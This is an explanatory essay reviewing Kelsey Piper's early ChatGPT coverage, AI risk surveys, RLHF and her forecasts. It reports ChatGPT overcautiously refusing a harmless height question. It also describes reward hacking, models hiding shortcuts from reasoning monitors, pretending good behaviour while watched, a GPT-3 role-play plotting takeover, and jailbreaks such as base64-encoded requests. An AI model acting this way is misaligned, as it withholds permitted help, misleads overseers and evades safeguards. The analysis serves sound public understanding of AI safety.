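# Kelsey Piper's early coverage of ChatGPT, December 2022 to February 2023

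## What had Piper argued about AI before ChatGPT came out?

Kelsey Piper is an American journalist who was covering artificial intelligence (AI) for the news site Vox when the San Francisco company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. She had written since 2018 for Future Perfect, a Vox section inspired by effective altruism, the movement that tries to find where effort does the most good. As a student at Stanford University, she founded the campus effective altruism group. Many effective altruists worry about disasters that could end or cripple civilisation, and Piper has used journalism to make such dangers, and ways of reducing them, better known. From her first year at Vox she wrote about AI risk, here the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Vox published her long explainer "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity"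 in December 2018. She restated her view of where the technology was heading at length two days before ChatGPT's release.

### The feature of 28 November 2022

Much of Piper's piece, "AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating", is about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. She told readers that GPT-3 had largely written her opening paragraph. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it estimates how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can answer questions this way because, in ordinary writing, answers tend to follow questions.

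Piper's argument starts from the size of AI systems. GPT-3 is a neural network, a web of simulated neurons whose connections grow stronger or weaker during training. Researchers began exploring the idea in the 1940s, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt showed with a simple pattern-recogniser that it could work. But it only started to beat other methods in the 2010s, when computers had become as much as a trillion times more powerful than in Rosenblatt's day. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, had told Piper in 2019 that such systems are "scalable". She explained that they get better with more data and more money spent on training, and that nobody had yet found where this stops. As examples, she wrote that GPT-3 could generally do what GPT-2 could not, and that a newer model called InstructGPT would probably succeed where GPT-3 failed. InstructGPT is a poor example, because OpenAI made it by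 training GPT-3 further on people's ratings of its answers, and the gain did not come from making it bigger.

Piper then argued that understanding had not kept up. Programmers used to write the rules a program followed, so they knew why it did what it did. With a neural network, engineers may find that a small tweak improves the results a lot and have no idea why. She thought this would get worse because larger networks are harder to interpret.

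Companies were spending billions of dollars to develop more advanced AI, and many of them said their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do everything a human mind can do. Piper conceded that the language models of 2022 lacked common sense in many areas, made mistakes a child would not make and stated falsehoods without hesitation. This did not reassure her, because so much money was going into removing those limits.

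The last part of Piper's argument is about goals and draws on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell describes a system that optimises a function of many variables when its objective depends on only some of them. The system will push any of the others to an extreme if that helps the objective even slightly. Suppose the objective counts a factory's output but not the state of the river next to it. A weak optimiser may do the river little harm, but a very strong one will use the river up, without malice, if that raises output. Piper's own examples were poisoning the atmosphere or unleashing a plague because that was the most effective route to some other end. Alignment is the researchers' term for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and Piper warned in passing that good outward behaviour may be much easier to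 train than good goals.

Piper argued that AI differs from other dangerous technologies because a runaway AI could resist efforts to stop it. She quoted Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who compared such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to stop anyone from cleaning it up. She also pointed out that the worry is old. Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, and his colleague I. J. Good thought international competition would make this impossible to prevent.

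Piper gave opposing views little space. She spent a sentence or two on the view of Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, that an AI would not want to take over the world. Russell's argument is a partial reply, because a capable system with an incomplete objective could be dangerous without wanting that. But it doesn't settle whether engineers would build a system that powerful without first noticing and correcting what was missing from its objective. Piper's case requires that they would, and she based this on how poorly neural networks were understood and on the commercial pressure for quick fixes. Both problems were real in 2022, but they don't establish how likely the bad outcome is.

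She was more tentative about policy. She found it bizarre that the industry was left to regulate itself. She wrote that slowing the development of very powerful systems might be the most helpful regulation, but that technology companies would hate it and people in Washington feared it would let China get there first. She called that fear not entirely unjustified, but thought acting on it risked rushing out systems that nobody controlled.

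### Her test with GPT-3

The feature includes a small experiment in which Piper asked GPT-3 to play an AI bent on taking over humanity and to add its "real thoughts" in brackets after each normal reply. She then offered it jobs. When she told it that it would teach reading to struggling pupils, GPT-3 produced a polite acceptance, followed by a bracketed plan to collect data on the pupils, find patterns in human behaviour and use them to gain control. When she asked about a cure for cancer, it gave a cautious, helpful answer and, in brackets, a scheme to make an incurable cancer that would kill billions.

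Piper thought this showed that even a fairly simple language model could claim its plans were harmless while producing reasoning about how they would hurt people. She wrote that it did not show GPT-3 was evil or plotting anything, because the model was following her instruction to act a part.

That reading is fair, though the result is modest. She had asked for both the polite replies and the bracketed "real thoughts", so the test is evidence of what GPT-3 could write, not of what it would do unasked. The bracketed text didn't reveal the program's inner workings either, because GPT-3 generated it the same way as the replies, one likely word after another. Stories about scheming machines would have given it plenty to draw on.

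Another experiment, which she mentions only briefly, seems to have affected her more. She told GPT-3 to answer as an extremely intelligent and thoughtful person would, and its answers immediately improved. She described this as the moment she realised that AI was unlike earlier technologies, and compared it to the story of Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who was frightened when a robot held up a ball. Language models predict how a text will continue, so describing a thoughtful speaker makes thoughtful sentences more likely. A careless question could therefore hide much of what the model could do.

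A reader who recommended the feature on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, thought it was one of the best introductions to AI risk for newcomers. The reader also pointed out that Piper had exaggerated when she wrote that college professors were "tearing their hair out" over programs that write essays as well as a typical undergraduate. The article she linked to in support described how chatbots could in theory do college homework, but it didn't report that any professors were distressed. The reader also doubted that many newcomers would follow Russell's *n* and *k*, and noticed something missing from her account of what AI researchers believe.

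### The survey she relied on

To show that the fear in her title was widespread, Piper cited a summer 2022 survey in which 48% of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance that the effects of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". She wrote that nearly half of "the smartest people working on AI" believed there was at least a 1 in 10 chance that their life's work could contribute to the annihilation of humanity.

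The percentage is correct. It comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied, some only in part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later paper by the same team (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), reports that only 559 people answered this question. Piper's "nearly half" was therefore about 270 people.

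Her paraphrase goes further than the data in several places. The people surveyed had published at two good conferences, so they were qualified, but they weren't chosen as the smartest people in the field, and five in six of those contacted did not reply. The question also told respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a person who doubted this would ever happen could still give a high number. "Extremely bad" also covers more than annihilation. But AI Impacts asked smaller groups directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answers were 5% and 10%, depending on the wording.

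The omission that the forum reader noticed matters more. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and the median answer was 5%. Piper reported that the median respondent thought AI was more likely to be good than bad but carried a real risk of catastrophe. However, she gave no number for that risk and based her most striking sentence on the more worried half of respondents.

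Other answers in the same survey were mixed. She reported that 69% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents were also shown the passage from Russell that she quoted, and 58% called the problem it described very important or among the most important in the field. But 40% thought it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, while 27% thought it more valuable. Grace and colleagues later reported that 59% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding AI research.

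The survey has since drawn criticism for its wording. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 repeat objected that merely asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea, and they raised the survey's ties to effective altruist money. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it split respondents at random among three versions of the extinction question, and that the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one phrasing, but it is a weaker answer to the critics, since all three versions mention extinction.

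Surveys that asked different questions found less alarm. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 poll of researchers who publish on computational linguistics, the field closest to language models. In that poll, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. A University College London team later put a milder question to 4,260 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as much of each, and 9% saw more risks. A researcher could see more benefits than risks and still put the chance of disaster at 10%, so the London figures do not refute Piper's, though they give a different picture of the field's mood than her title did.

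The share Piper quoted, of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, fell from 48% to 38% in the latest repeat of the survey with published results. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from six publication venues in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out. The mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Katja Grace, who leads the work, wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round should be out soon, in reply to a question from AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from November 2026, still used the 2023 answers for comparison.

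"Nearly half" would thus have been "well over a third" a year later. Piper's broader claim, that serious fear of catastrophe was common among researchers, still held in the repeat survey. It is also consistent with a separate survey, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

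### What OpenAI released two days later

ChatGPT was a web page where anyone who signed up could type a question or request, get an answer in seconds and ask a follow-up. OpenAI called it a research preview and charged nothing for it. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which succeeded the GPT-3 that Piper had tested.

OpenAI had tuned this model for conversation with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training that rewards a model for the kind of answers people rate highly. A plain language model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. To change that, OpenAI first had people write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate them. People then ranked alternative answers to the same request from best to worst, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model to predict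 how highly people would rate an answer. The chatbot then produced many answers, the second model scored them, and training adjusted the chatbot towards answers that scored well.

The method rewards answers people like, which are often clear, polite and useful, but it does not directly reward truth. OpenAI's launch announcement warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong or made no sense, and that this was hard to fix, partly because the reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check against. ChatGPT could fail to answer a question, then answer it correctly when the wording changed slightly. It was also wordy, tended to guess what an unclear question meant instead of asking, and sometimes showed bias or carried out harmful requests despite being trained to refuse them.

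Piper returned to the subject in three articles for Vox over the following weeks:

- December 2022: "ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI's astounding progress"
- January 2023: "Think AI was impressive last year? Wait until you see what's coming."
- February 2023: "Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?"

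## What did she say ChatGPT could and could not do, and how long did she expect its faults to last?

In her first article on the chatbot, *ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI's astounding progress* (December 2022), Piper praised it as funny, inventive and engaging but warned that it was "totally untrustworthy". She urged readers to try it whenever the overloaded servers allowed.

### What ChatGPT did well and badly

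Piper wrote that ChatGPT sounded by default like a college student writing an essay for class. It could change its style on request, and it wrote better when told to follow the house style of the New Yorker. It would attempt Shakespeare, but the rhythm was usually poor in anything meant to be spoken aloud. She thought it was especially good at retelling great philosophy and literature in the voice of a 1920s mobster or a 1990s rapper. It could also be funny, though she found it hard to tell whether it meant to be. She printed none of its writing and reported no tests to support these judgments.

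Other journalists were just as impressed. In *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*, Kevin Roose (2022) of the New York Times called ChatGPT the best chatbot ever available to the public. He said it could write jokes, some of them funny, as well as working code and college-level essays. A column in the Deccan Herald praised its humour and mimicry.

ChatGPT's marks varied a great deal. Rebecca Heilweil, a colleague of Piper's at Vox, reported several in Recode's *AI Is Finally Good at Stuff, and That's a Problem* (2022). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had asked his students to produce essays with OpenAI's technology. The essays fell short of an A but were reasonable, and they got past a popular plagiarism checker. A computer science professor at the University of North Carolina gave the chatbot his final exam, and it got a perfect score. One Twitter user put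 its result on a mock SAT, the American college admissions test, at around the 52nd percentile. In HeraldNet's *Don't blink; AI like ChatGPT is improving quickly* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen reported that it got a D on a colleague's undergraduate exam in labour economics.

Piper wrote that ChatGPT frequently made up nonsense, that users could still sometimes coax it into racist or hateful remarks, and that it was often silly or evasive on anything near a controversial topic.

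She gave no example of a made-up answer, but the programmers' site Stack Overflow had already temporarily barred users from posting ChatGPT's answers, within a week of the launch. Kahn (2022) explained in *Is ChatGPT the end of trust?* that many of the answers looked convincing but were wrong, and that the site's volunteers were taking too long to find the errors. ChatGPT wrote false answers as fluently and confidently as true ones, so users could tell them apart only by checking.

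Her example of evasion was ChatGPT's response to the question of whether men are typically taller than women. It sometimes replied that it was offensive to generalise about a group of people on the basis of gender. Men are taller on average, and saying so doesn't imply that every man is taller than every woman. ChatGPT's reply would be sensible if someone had claimed that women are bad at maths, but it makes no sense as an answer to a question about measured heights.

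Piper blamed this on OpenAI's "desperate effort" to prevent hateful output, which is plausible given the training method. Models apply what they learn through RLHF to new questions, so if polite refusals scored well on questions that invited prejudice, the model could also refuse harmless questions with similar wording. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) later acknowledged that its models could become too cautious after this training, and that unclear instructions to the raters were one cause of unwanted behaviour.

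The evasion was also inconsistent. Piper noted that ChatGPT did not always object to the height question. It would say at length that it was only a language model with no beliefs or opinions, then express some when a user worded the request cleverly.

### "Don't embarrass OpenAI"

Piper joked that if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on something like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the first law was "don't embarrass OpenAI". Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human, so Piper was suggesting that OpenAI had given its own reputation the priority that Asimov gave to human safety.

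She thought the motive was easy to understand because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned partly from the messages people sent it. Some users sent it racist material, and within a day it was posting racist messages. Microsoft took it offline and apologised. Piper wrote that no reputable AI company wanted its creation to do the same.

Tay explains the companies' caution better than it explains ChatGPT's faults, because ChatGPT's underlying model did not change as people talked to it. Companies also feared being embarrassed by mistakes, not only by hateful remarks. Kahn relayed a CNBC report that Google employees had asked why the company had not released its chatbot, LaMDA, more widely. Google's leaders answered that they had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt Google more, because people have to trust the answers it gives them. Some of ChatGPT's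 limits also protected others besides OpenAI. Roose noted, for example, that the chatbot refused to give instructions for illegal activities.

Users soon found jailbreaks, ways of wording a request to get an answer that OpenAI had trained the model not to give. Piper called getting round the limits "eminently doable", but she drew few conclusions from it in December. She mentioned it in half a sentence while explaining why OpenAI wanted an inoffensive product, then said that ChatGPT was useful despite its flaws. Heilweil was more specific about the danger, reporting that it was not difficult to trick the chatbot into giving advice on "evil and nefarious activities". Such advice is worse than embarrassing because somebody could follow it.

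### Did the next model remove the faults?

Piper wrote that many of the flaws would be "edited away" with more research and effort, "quite possibly very soon", since OpenAI's next major language model was only weeks or months off. She did not say which flaws she meant. Roose went further about jailbreaks, predicting that future releases would "almost certainly close these loopholes" and others that nobody had yet discovered. Heilweil gave no timetable, but she warned readers not to take comfort in the chatbot's limitations, because AI kept getting better.

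A discouraging early sign came in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. *AI #1*, a newsletter from that month, reports that when a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and told the user off for bad behaviour.

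GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so Piper was right about the timing. OpenAI's report on it covers all the faults she had named:

- **Made-up answers:** GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, which it had designed to catch models out. It still made up facts.
- **Hateful output:** On a standard set of prompts for testing this, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5.
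- **Evasion:** OpenAI started rewarding the model for answering harmless questions as well as for refusing harmful ones. An early version of GPT-4 had refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The later version warned against smoking and then listed some options.
- **Jailbreaks:** GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. OpenAI said that jailbreaks still existed.

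OpenAI was measuring its own product, but the measurements are specific, and the report is frank about the remaining faults. The faults shrank, some of them a lot, but none went away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 on the day of its release as "still flawed, still limited", Fortune (2023) reported.

"Edited" turned out to describe how the improvement happened quite well. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from its initial training on text, and that RLHF barely affected them. But on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF and much better after it. Piper later helped draft a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence that made a similar distinction, attributing the startling progress of language models both to making them larger and to "schlep", the laborious work of turning them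 into usable systems.

With this further training, OpenAI made GPT-4 more truthful overall but made its confidence less useful for spotting made-up answers. Before the training, the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions was a good guide to how often it was right. Afterwards, it was a significantly worse guide.

### Her forecasts for 2023

In her January article, Piper warned readers against inferring much from what AI systems could not yet do. GPT-4's results soon gave her warning some support. GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth. But GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination, and both models got 2 out of 5 on each of the two Advanced Placement English exams. It is hard to know in advance whether a weakness will disappear within months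 or persist in the next model.

Some limits lasted longer. Heilweil found in 2022 that riddles easily tripped ChatGPT up. SimpleBench, a more recent test, has over 200 questions, many of them trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on it. The makers claimed on their website that these people beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed that claim out.

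Piper also made four forecasts about what 2023 would bring:

- image models that could handle several interacting figures
- text generators that human raters would judge better than ChatGPT on nearly every question
- regular use of coding assistants by more than 1 in 10 software engineers
- at least three AI assistants or "friends" better than Siri or Alexa

Vox has no scorecard for these forecasts. Her section, Future Perfect, published a list of predictions with probabilities, *23 things we think will happen in 2023*, and promised to report back on them a year later. Piper signed none of the entries, two of which were about AI. Dylan Matthews gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-4, and Sigal Samuel gave a 90% chance that a company would knowingly release a biased image or video model.

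The forecast about coding assistants came true easily. In *Hype or not?* (2023), Stack Overflow's summary of its annual survey, 44% of developers said they used AI tools in their work, and another 26% planned to soon. GitHub got 92% in a survey of American developers, as Fortune (2023) reported in June, but GitHub is a Microsoft company that sells a popular coding assistant, so it had an interest in a high number. Neither figure measures quite what Piper forecast, because using AI tools isn't necessarily the same as using a coding assistant regularly. In the Stack Overflow survey, Shein (2023) reported, developers named ChatGPT more often than GitHub Copilot, by 83% to 56%. Still, if only a quarter of Stack Overflow's 44% had been regular users of coding assistants, she would have been right. Developers didn't have to trust the tools to use them, since Stack Overflow found in the same survey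 that only 42% trusted the accuracy of their output.

Her forecast about text generators was too strong. The best evidence is a blind comparison in which OpenAI took 5,214 requests from users and showed people one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, in random order. People preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time, which is a clear win but far short of "nearly every question". OpenAI had removed sensitive requests and very short ones, so the comparison provides little evidence about the evasiveness Piper complained of. Some of the remaining 30% must be noise, because people choose almost at random when both answers are good. Fortune noted that OpenAI itself described the difference between the models as subtle in casual conversation. GPT-4's share fell to 61.1% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-3.5, according to a separate passage in OpenAI's safety documentation. But Piper's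 forecast was about the ChatGPT of January 2023, so the higher figure is the fairer test.

The image forecast was roughly right. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in autumn 2023, followed descriptions of scenes with several figures much better than its predecessor, though it still sometimes misplaced things. Piper didn't define "handle", so a strict judge could rate her forecast less favourably. She was still trying to prevent such mistakes when she wrote her predictions for 2026 in The Argument, the magazine she had moved to. The instructions for her AI-made illustration of a playground specified physically sensible construction, with poles that reached the ground.

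Whether she was right about assistants depends on what "better" means. If it means better at conversation, she was right. By the end of 2023 the public could use ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, one more than her forecast required, and all of them could hold a conversation or explain an idea far better than Siri or Alexa. But people mostly used Siri and Alexa to set timers, play music and switch on lights, which the new chatbots did badly or not at all.

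### The end of the college essay

Piper thought ChatGPT's most immediate implication was that the essays college students write for class would "likely become a thing of the past". Many people were saying so that month. *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, lists articles on the subject, including The Atlantic's "ChatGPT will end High School English" and one in Slate arguing that AI could be great for college essays. Kahn asked a friend, a university professor, who said unequivocally that the term paper was finished and expected universities to rely on supervised exams instead.

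Kevin Scott, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, disagreed. He argued that the essay was only an "artifact", that the student's learning was what mattered, and that students would now act as the machine's editor and teacher, checking its facts and prompting it to do better work. Kahn replied that writing is a way of thinking, because it forces a person to put ideas in order, find evidence and consider objections. A student who only checks a chatbot's facts misses most of that. If Kahn is right, teachers have a good reason to keep setting essays even when a machine could write them.

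Early attempts to keep ChatGPT out of education did not go well. Halpern (2023) reported in the New Yorker that New York City's public schools banned it, then reversed the ban four months later, and that the schools chancellor called the ban "knee-jerk". A professor at Texas A&M University asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' work, got the false answer that the whole class had cheated, and threatened to fail everyone. Purpose-built detectors looked more promising at first. Kahn described a small trial in which one flagged all five ChatGPT essays it received, though some researchers doubted that it would work on later models.

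The disappearance of essays that Piper predicted has not happened so far, though she called it only "likely" and gave no date. Universities were still setting essays in 2025 and 2026, but many teachers had moved more of the writing into supervised exams, as Kahn's friend had expected. The assumption that an essay written at home is the student's own work has largely gone, which is a big change for teachers.

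### Her list of faults in late 2026

Made-up answers have lasted longest. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives May 2026 results for models on a set of very hard academic questions. The four most accurate models answered between 36% and 46% of the questions correctly, and they often gave wrong answers confidently. Their calibration errors, which measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, ranged from 38% to 51%. Newer models have come out since, and few people ask chatbots questions this hard, so everyday error rates are much lower.

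Easy questions still cause some trouble too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The test understates how reliable models are in ordinary use, because it uses questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

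Most of the remaining errors are of a kind that Piper could not have seen in 2022, because ChatGPT could not process images then. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them.

Chatbots have improved more on evasiveness, and a current one will normally just say that men are taller on average. People can still get round the limits on what chatbots will do, though it usually takes more skill and effort than it did in December 2022.

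## What did she think the launch showed about AI risk?

Piper spent most of *ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI's astounding progress* on the chatbot itself, but at the end she turned to AI risk. She thought ChatGPT made it clear that there was "at least a little — and maybe a lot — of substance" behind the hype and the fear about AI. The biggest names in Silicon Valley, she wrote, said openly that they wanted to build systems that surpass humans in every respect, although this carried a real chance of wiping humanity out. Many people dismissed such talk as hype, with some reason, since every startup promises to transform the world and earlier waves of optimism about AI had ended in disappointment.

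### Musk, Altman and the charge of hype

Her example was a Twitter exchange between Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had cofounded OpenAI and later left it. Musk called ChatGPT "scary good" and said that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off. Altman agreed, in the sense of an AI that posed, for example, "a huge cybersecurity risk". He added that real AGI could arrive within the next decade, and that people should take that risk extremely seriously too.

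Altman was talking about two different dangers, cybersecurity and AGI. An AI that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous in the hands of a criminal even if it does exactly what it is told. With AGI, Piper worried that nobody would be able to control it. ChatGPT could already write working code, so it supported the cybersecurity warning more directly than the AGI one.

That warning has held up well. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and slowed work on the model, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. This was less than four years after the warning, which fairly counts as "close". Altman's decade for AGI runs until December 2032.

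Altman also had a commercial interest in people believing that his products were powerful. Critics still accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. The motive is real, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are false.

By itself, a good chatbot is weak evidence about far stronger systems. In the 1960s some people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that turned their own statements back into questions, and it was not a step towards AGI. ChatGPT was better evidence because it could do things with right and wrong answers, such as passing exams. But the model underneath it had finished training in early 2022, and someone who had used GPT-3 as closely as Piper had would have known much of what ChatGPT could do.

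The trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and beyond, which Piper had described in November, is stronger support. The Planned Obsolescence post she helped draft argues explicitly that progress had surprised most experts, and that the scaling and engineering behind it were both likely to improve rapidly. If so, ChatGPT was part of a continuing trend of rapid progress. Her December wording, "at least a little", was cautious enough for the evidence she had.

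Piper also needed an argument about goals, because a trend in ability doesn't show what a very capable system would do with that ability.

### Good behaviour and good goals

In her November feature, Piper had warned that good outward behaviour may be easier to train than good goals. She cited Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, who had warned that quick fixes would push a system to make its behaviour "look as desirable as possible" to researchers, while knowingly disregarding what they intended whenever that conflicted with getting more reward.

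Training methods such as RLHF are limited because they respond only to a model's behaviour. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever the code it writes passes a set of tests. A model that tries to write good code and a model that tries to pass the tests will usually get the same score, so the training does little to favour the first. The two models behave differently when there is a way to pass the tests without writing good code. If the company catches the model cheating and penalises it, the model may stop cheating, or it may continue where the company doesn't look. Its scores would be much the same either way.

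Scott Alexander drew a similar lesson from ChatGPT's failures in a December 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI had worked hard to make the chatbot inoffensive, but users got past its restrictions within days. For instance, it would explain how to hotwire a car if they wrote the request in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Alexander compared this with an experiment by Redwood Research, a safety group that had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. Redwood had to find and penalize about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. If every further 6,000 halved it again, which Alexander thought possible, 60,000 would still leave about a thousandth of the original failures. That may be acceptable when the failures are rude remarks, but not when a single failure would be a disaster.

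He expected OpenAI to solve its immediate public relations problem, much as Piper expected it to edit the flaws away. He worried more about later systems. ChatGPT was too "dumb", he wrote, to understand that it was being trained, but a smart AI that did not want to be punished could pretend to be good while people watched and misbehave afterwards.

Alexander's two worries need different evidence. A chatbot that gives hotwiring instructions in base64 is doing what its user asked. This shows that OpenAI's control was incomplete, but not that the chatbot had aims of its own. The argument also risks being impossible to refute. If bad behaviour proves that companies can't control their models, and good behaviour might be pretence, then nothing a model does could be reassuring. The best reply is that researchers can test a prediction that follows from the argument. If training on visible behaviour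 mostly changes what is visible, then penalising a model for admitting to something should reduce the admissions more than it reduces what the model was admitting to.

Google came across a case of this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the model's safety card:

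- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the silence about them. Google says it avoids penalising its models' reasoning, and it gave this run as an example of why.

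The result fits Piper's argument well, within limits. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, and even at the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. The model need not have planned to deceive anyone when it left out the others, since the penalty made certain words less likely as it trained. But the omissions are still a problem for anyone who relies on the written reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

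### Would an AI want to take over?

Yann LeCun, whose objection Piper had mentioned in November, argued that an AI would have no wish to take over. In Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because evolution favoured it in social primates, they argued, but engineers have no reason to build it into a machine, and intelligence alone won't produce it.

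The usual reply is that an AI could seek power without any such drive, because power is useful for almost any goal. Piper had illustrated this in her 2018 explainer, and the New York Times brought her example to a much larger audience in its morning newsletter a week after ChatGPT's launch. *A Smarter Robot* (Lopez, 2022) described a program asked to estimate a number. The program has no wish to rule anyone, but it works out that more computing power would improve the estimate, notices that humans are using the world's computers for other things, and destroys humanity so that it can finish undisturbed.

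Lopez told readers who found this implausible to consider that ChatGPT's users had already got it to say racist and sexist things despite OpenAI's efforts. This is weak support for the same reason the base64 trick is. The estimate example is also extreme, because it requires a program that can defeat humanity but does not understand, or does not care, that nobody wanted it to do so for the sake of an estimate. In her argument about goals, Lopez tries to explain how a program could understand this and not care. She says a company that can check only behaviour may end up with a system that understands what people want but pursues something else.

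LeCun also argues that people would notice. In a public debate with Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, he said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it," according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a January 2024 article in Jacobin magazine. Piper partly agreed with him about this, and her February article is about what could go wrong.

### The race

When Microsoft announced its ChatGPT-style search engine on 7 February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "the race starts today". Google, Meta and the Chinese search company Baidu were hurrying to respond. In *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?*, Piper wrote that the word "race" made her wince. She did not mind if Microsoft took some of Google's search business, but she thought powerful AI was more like a skyscraper or a crewed rocket than a website, and should not be built by trying things to see how they fail.

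Even the people who had started the race seemed uneasy. Altman had recently described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". Google responded to ChatGPT by "recalibrating" how much risk it would accept. Altman called this disappointing and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful.

Piper worried that companies would keep using methods that had worked on weak systems. She asked readers to imagine a parent who can always tell when a 3-year-old is lying, and so can prevent misbehaviour by asking about it. The same plan will fail with a teenager, who lies better. The comparison is a good one because the parent gets no warning. The answers sound as reassuring as ever, and the method has worked for years. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating is a similar plan, and the Google run shows one way it could fail.

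She was more hopeful about the researchers. She wrote that most were not reckless, and that if they saw terrifying signs of deception or advanced planning in their own lab, "they'll stop!" She thought even those who doubted that alignment was a serious problem would do so. But a company in a winner-takes-all market thinks mainly about whether a rival will release first, and safety checks take time. She repeated her November warning that rivalry with China could have the same effect.

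The comparison is in some tension with the hope, because if a system becomes good at deceiving people, its makers may never see the signs that would lead them to stop. Piper partly allowed for this by making her optimism depend on "good enough visibility into the problem", which in effect meant that the alarming signs had to appear while models were still bad at hiding them.

Piper gave OpenAI credit for planning against a race. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was unusual for a company, but it was easy to avoid because OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI.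 The clause doesn't help if two companies each believe they are the careful one. OpenAI was still competing hard with Anthropic and Google in late 2026.

### Did they stop?

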